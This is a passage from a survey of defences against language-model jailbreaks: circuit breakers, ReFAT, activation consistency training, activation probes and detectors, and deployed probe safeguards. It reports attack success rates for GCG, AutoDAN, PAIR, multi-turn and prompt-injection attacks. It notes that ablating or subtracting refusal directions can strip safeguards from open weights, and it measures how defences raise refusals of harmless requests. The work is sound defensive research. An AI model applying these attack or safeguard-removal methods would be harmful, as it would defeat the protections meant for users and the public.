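| Latent adversarial training | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT's clearest advantage is against ablation, the attack it trains on. Later work found other refusal directions, and ablating one of those might still succeed. Latent adversarial training did better than ReFAT against GCG and worse against PAIR, but the comparison used a model trained by another group, so differences in training data may have affected the results.

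ReFAT needs far less computation than R2D2, though the saving is smaller than Yu and colleagues claim. They report 1,700 times fewer total passes, but their own counts are 2,572 passes for R2D2 and 2.5 for ReFAT, a ratio of about 1,030. The 1,700 figure fits only the forward passes.

ReFAT seems to cause few extra refusals of harmless requests. The share of XSTest requests answered barely changed on Llama and Gemma. On Mistral it fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, but ordinary refusal training caused the same drop. However, the models were tested on only 100 XSTest requests after training on 150 others from the same set, so they could refuse unfamiliar harmless requests more often.

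Some GCG suffixes still worked after the training, often producing answers in another language or in slang. The researchers computed the refusal direction using ordinary English requests, and they suggest using a more varied set of requests.

### Circuit breakers

A model that has not refused still has to write the harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, target that later stage. They train the model so that its activations on harmful answers no longer resemble the original model's, while its activations on ordinary conversations stay the same:

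$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The text $x_s$ contains a harmful answer and $x_r$ is ordinary conversation. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ shift the emphasis from the first term to the second during training. If the original activation on a harmful answer is (3, 4), the first term is largest when the new activation is also (3, 4) and zero when the new activation is perpendicular, such as (4, −3). If an attack gets a model trained this way to begin a harmful answer, the computation that would normally produce the rest of the answer fails.

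Across nine attacks and a condition with no attack, the average success rate, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. Even direct edits to the refusal representation succeeded 8.7% of the time on Llama, down from 91.2%. This fits the design, because the defence doesn't rely on the model's refusals.

Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%, but the models refused more ordinary requests. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

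In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) later found that the first evaluation had overestimated the defence's robustness to attacks on the model's input vectors. Their stronger version of such an attack succeeded every time.

Attacks that use only text also worked. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Llama with circuit breakers on ten harmful goals, using a second model to pursue each goal over up to ten turns. These attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than on the original Llama. Zou and colleagues had tested only single-turn conversations.

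### Why IRIS has several success rates against circuit breakers

Huang and colleagues also tested IRIS, their attack with a refusal penalty, on the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3, using prompts they had found on the ordinary Llama-3. IRIS succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, which they compare with 2.5% for GCG.

This tenfold gap does not measure the benefit of an internal target. The 2.5% comes from the circuit-breaker paper, in which GCG attacked the defended model directly, with a separate search for each request. The 25% is the success rate of the best of 50 prompts, found with a search based on AutoDAN. If a request counts as a success when any of the 50 prompts works, the rate rises to 65%.

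The rates on AdvBench are higher still:

| Attack | Requests | Judge | Success on Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN with IRIS | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 25% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | 46% |
| GCG with IRIS | AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | 74% |
| AutoDAN | AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | 34% |

The first two rows use the same kind of search but differ in both requests and judges, so they can't show how much each difference matters. The prompts may do better on AdvBench because Huang and colleagues found and selected them using other requests from that set. The 74% also comes from a different search method, so it isn't directly comparable with the 25%.

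The last row is the best comparison for judging the refusal penalty. Adding IRIS to AutoDAN raised the success rate from 34% to 46%, or six more requests out of 50. On the circuit-breaker version of Mistral, adding IRIS lowered the rate from 70% to 56%. The tests show that circuit breakers are vulnerable to transferred prompts, but give only mixed evidence that an internal target makes those prompts more effective.

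### Training a jailbreak to look like the plain request

A model may refuse a plain harmful request but answer a disguised version. Activation consistency training teaches it to process both versions in the same way. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied this existing method to five open models that reason before answering. The loss is

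$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{l}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\text{new}}^{(l,t)}(x_{\text{jailbreak}})-h_{\text{old}}^{(l,t)}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\rVert^2$$

The sums cover every layer $l$ and the last few template tokens $t$ before the model starts to reason. These tokens are the same in both prompts. In the two-number example, if the plain request gives (5, 5) and the jailbreak gives (2, 1), the loss is 9 + 16 = 25. Training reduces the loss by moving the jailbreak's activation towards (5, 5).

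Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs of requests for each model, and 100 harmless requests to limit side effects. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same pairs with a method that targets the output, teaching the model to respond to the jailbreak with the reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the plain request.

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, activation training reduced the success rate to 4% or less on four of the five models. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on nearly every request to the undefended models, but almost never on three of the models with activation training. Output training also helped, but much less reliably.

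They also tested both methods against prompt injection. For GPT-OSS-20B, the better defence depended on the attacker. On one fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. The trained attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time after output training and 37.0% after activation training. On a small Gemma 4 model, neither method was effective against the trained attacker.

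Activation training may be more robust because it acts before the reasoning begins. The researchers replaced a defended model's reasoning with text in which the undefended model had decided to comply. Models with output training often then gave the harmful answer, while those with activation training generally refused.

Shah and colleagues measured what the training had changed by subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's and averaging the differences at each layer. Adding the resulting directions to the original Qwen3-8B's activations at the highest strength made it refuse nearly all jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless requests. At moderate strengths, the model refused almost no harmless requests but caught fewer jailbreaks.

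The 21% figure describes the original model with the direction added, not a model that went through the training. For the trained models, the main measure of side effects was MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Activation training lowered MMLU scores by a few points, but MMLU doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Subtracting the same direction from the trained Qwen3-8B made it comply with most jailbreaks again. Someone with the weights could therefore undo this defence much as they can remove ordinary refusals. Shah and colleagues also warn that attackers with access to gradients may get past it, and its resistance to prompt searches like IRIS or subspace rerouting is unknown. Because the training copies the model's response to the plain request, it does not prevent the model from answering harmful requests that it already answers when asked directly.

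### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

A detector leaves the model unchanged and uses its activations to decide whether to block a request. Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with probes that stop the answer when the activations look harmful. They set the probes to refuse about as many WildChat requests as the circuit-breaker models did. On Llama-3, the average success rate over four attacks and a no-attack condition was 32.6% without a defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the probes.

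Hu and colleagues had found a strong refusal signal just after the harmful word, where a suffix cannot alter it. They built a detector, SALO, to use this signal. SALO checks every token of the prompt at several layers and bases its decision on the strongest signals. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing known jailbreaks.

The table shows the share of attack prompts that each detector caught when set to flag 10% of the harmless XSTest requests. The third column shows the share that failed without any detector.

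| Model | Attack | Failed anyway | Linear probe | SALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 44.6% | 71.0% | 96.5% |
| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN | 3.2% | 32.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 71.2% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoDAN | 55.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 88.3% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AutoDAN | 54.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

SALO's result for AutoDAN on Mistral is strong evidence, because nearly all of those prompts would have worked without it. The result for GCG on Llama is much weaker evidence. Only 11.7% of those prompts worked without SALO, and SALO missed 14.6% of all the prompts, so it could have missed every one that worked.

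When Hu and colleagues averaged the signal over the prompt instead of using its strongest value, detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to zero, because the few tokens that carry the signal made little difference to the average.

A detector must also be tested against attackers who know about it. In one such test on a sample of AdvBench requests, SALO caught 84.3% of the prompts, and only 7% produced a harmful answer. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of attack and a small set of requests. SALO also depends on the model recognising the harmful meaning of a request, and the researchers have not established how well it works on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

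XSTest consists of unusually difficult cases, so flagging 10% of it would not mean blocking 10% of normal use. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a detector for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of adding one at a time. With the detector, refusals on XSTest rose from 12.22% to 15.56%, while refusals on ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions averaged 0.74%. Two other defences refused fewer than 1% of the ordinary questions but raised XSTest refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points. Tests of general ability can therefore miss most of the unnecessary refusals that a defence causes.

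*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* describes a defence that steers the model by adding its refusal direction, but only when a detector finds a likely jailbreak. In one test on HarmBench requests, this lowered the attack success rate from 93.5% to 5.5%. At first, the detector flagged 78% of harmless requests placed inside jailbreak templates, but it flagged none of them after the researchers added difficult harmless examples to its training. Most harmless requests then pass through without steering, which avoids the mistaken refusals that constant steering can cause.

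### Probes in deployed safeguards

AI companies have started using activation probes in their products because they cost very little to run. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar size could double the cost of a service, while a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed.

Anthropic's safeguard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combines probes with separate classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that scores each token as the conversation proceeds. During training, they average these scores over the last $M$ tokens:

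$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(w\cdot h_{t-k}+b\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset. Averaging prevents one odd token from marking a whole conversation as harmful. With a window of four tokens, scores of −4, −4, 8 and −4 average −1, which still counts as harmless.

The probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Because the first stage only triggers another check, it can raise many false alarms without causing refusals. The full system used about 40 times less computation than running a single large classifier on every exchange.

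In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version of the safeguard. Both figures include correct flags, so the rate of mistaken refusals is lower.

Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and none found a jailbreak that drew highly detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is a demanding test, but it doesn't prove that no such jailbreak exists. An earlier two-stage version without probes also withstood testers in Anthropic's bounty programme, but experts outside the programme later defeated it with considerable effort and automated tools.

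Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini. This is a difficult area for avoiding mistaken refusals, because harmful requests can look much like legitimate security work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One of their solutions is to take the highest score instead of an average:

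$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_j\big(v_k\cdot y_j\big)$$

The vector $y_j$ is a processed version of token $j$'s activation, and each of the $K$ vectors $v_k$ detects a different pattern. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens has 20 harmful ones that each score 5, and the rest score −1. The maximum is 5, but the average is about −0.99, which looks harmless. Hu and colleagues found the same problem with averaging.

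Their best probes matched classifiers that use Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and cost over 10,000 times less to run. Passing the 8% of requests with uncertain scores to a language model reduced errors further, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms when setting the probes.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques only slightly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. This need not conflict with Anthropic's results, because the probes Kramár and colleagues used read only the request, while Anthropic's system also monitors the answer and adds a separate classifier. Chua and colleagues found that signals of harmfulness that a jailbreak suppresses in the prompt can return while the model writes, so monitoring the answer may help.

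### Whether to publish faster attacks

Researchers who publish attacks have to judge whether defenders or attackers will benefit more. Cakar, Guan and Kehe defend publication in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, which introduced the fast search Soft-GCG. They argue that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes an attack, and that safety researchers need efficient attacks to find them before adversaries do. They also argue that a defence isn't reliable until it has withstood fast gradient-based attacks.

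Their case depends on several assumptions. They expect attackers' need for a model's weights to limit immediate harm, and they believe that the models now open to attack aren't capable enough to be very destructive. They also expect AI companies to fix weaknesses that researchers demonstrate, and they expect the lessons to apply to future models. The main risk they name is that attacks may improve before defences are ready. They also write that the need for weights shouldn't count as a lasting safeguard, so it is at best a temporary one.

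The history of circuit breakers supports their point about testing. The defence looked very strong, with an average attack success rate of 3.8%, until outside researchers tested it more thoroughly, helped by the code and models that Zou and colleagues had released. But those tests did not depend on a faster version of GCG. Soft-GCG's own results are also based on a phrase check, so they don't show how useful it would be to a safety tester looking for harmful answers.

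ReFAT is better evidence that publishing an attack can help defenders, because Yu and colleagues turned the ablation method into a training technique within months of its publication. But the 10a Labs survey of uncensored models found that the same method also helped people remove safeguards.

Timing is another reason for caution, because an attack can work immediately on every copy of an open model that people have already downloaded, while a better defence protects only the versions that developers release later. Faster publication may therefore make future models safer but existing ones more vulnerable.

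Akar gives a different justification in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*. He argues that his suffixes have limited value to attackers because they succeed at modest rates and transfer poorly. He used small models that were already public, and his paper includes no harmful answers. He aims to help defenders recognise inputs that imitate harmful steering vectors. Poor transfer limits the use of these suffixes against closed models. It offers less protection to a company that hosts an open model, because an attacker can search for suffixes on an identical copy. Other people could also improve the method.

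Shah and colleagues released their trained attackers along with their defence. They say the attackers target specific defended models and don't seem to transfer easily, and that other papers have already described stronger attacks. This is a reasonable justification for one release, but researchers can make the same argument for each new paper, even if the papers together make attacks much easier.
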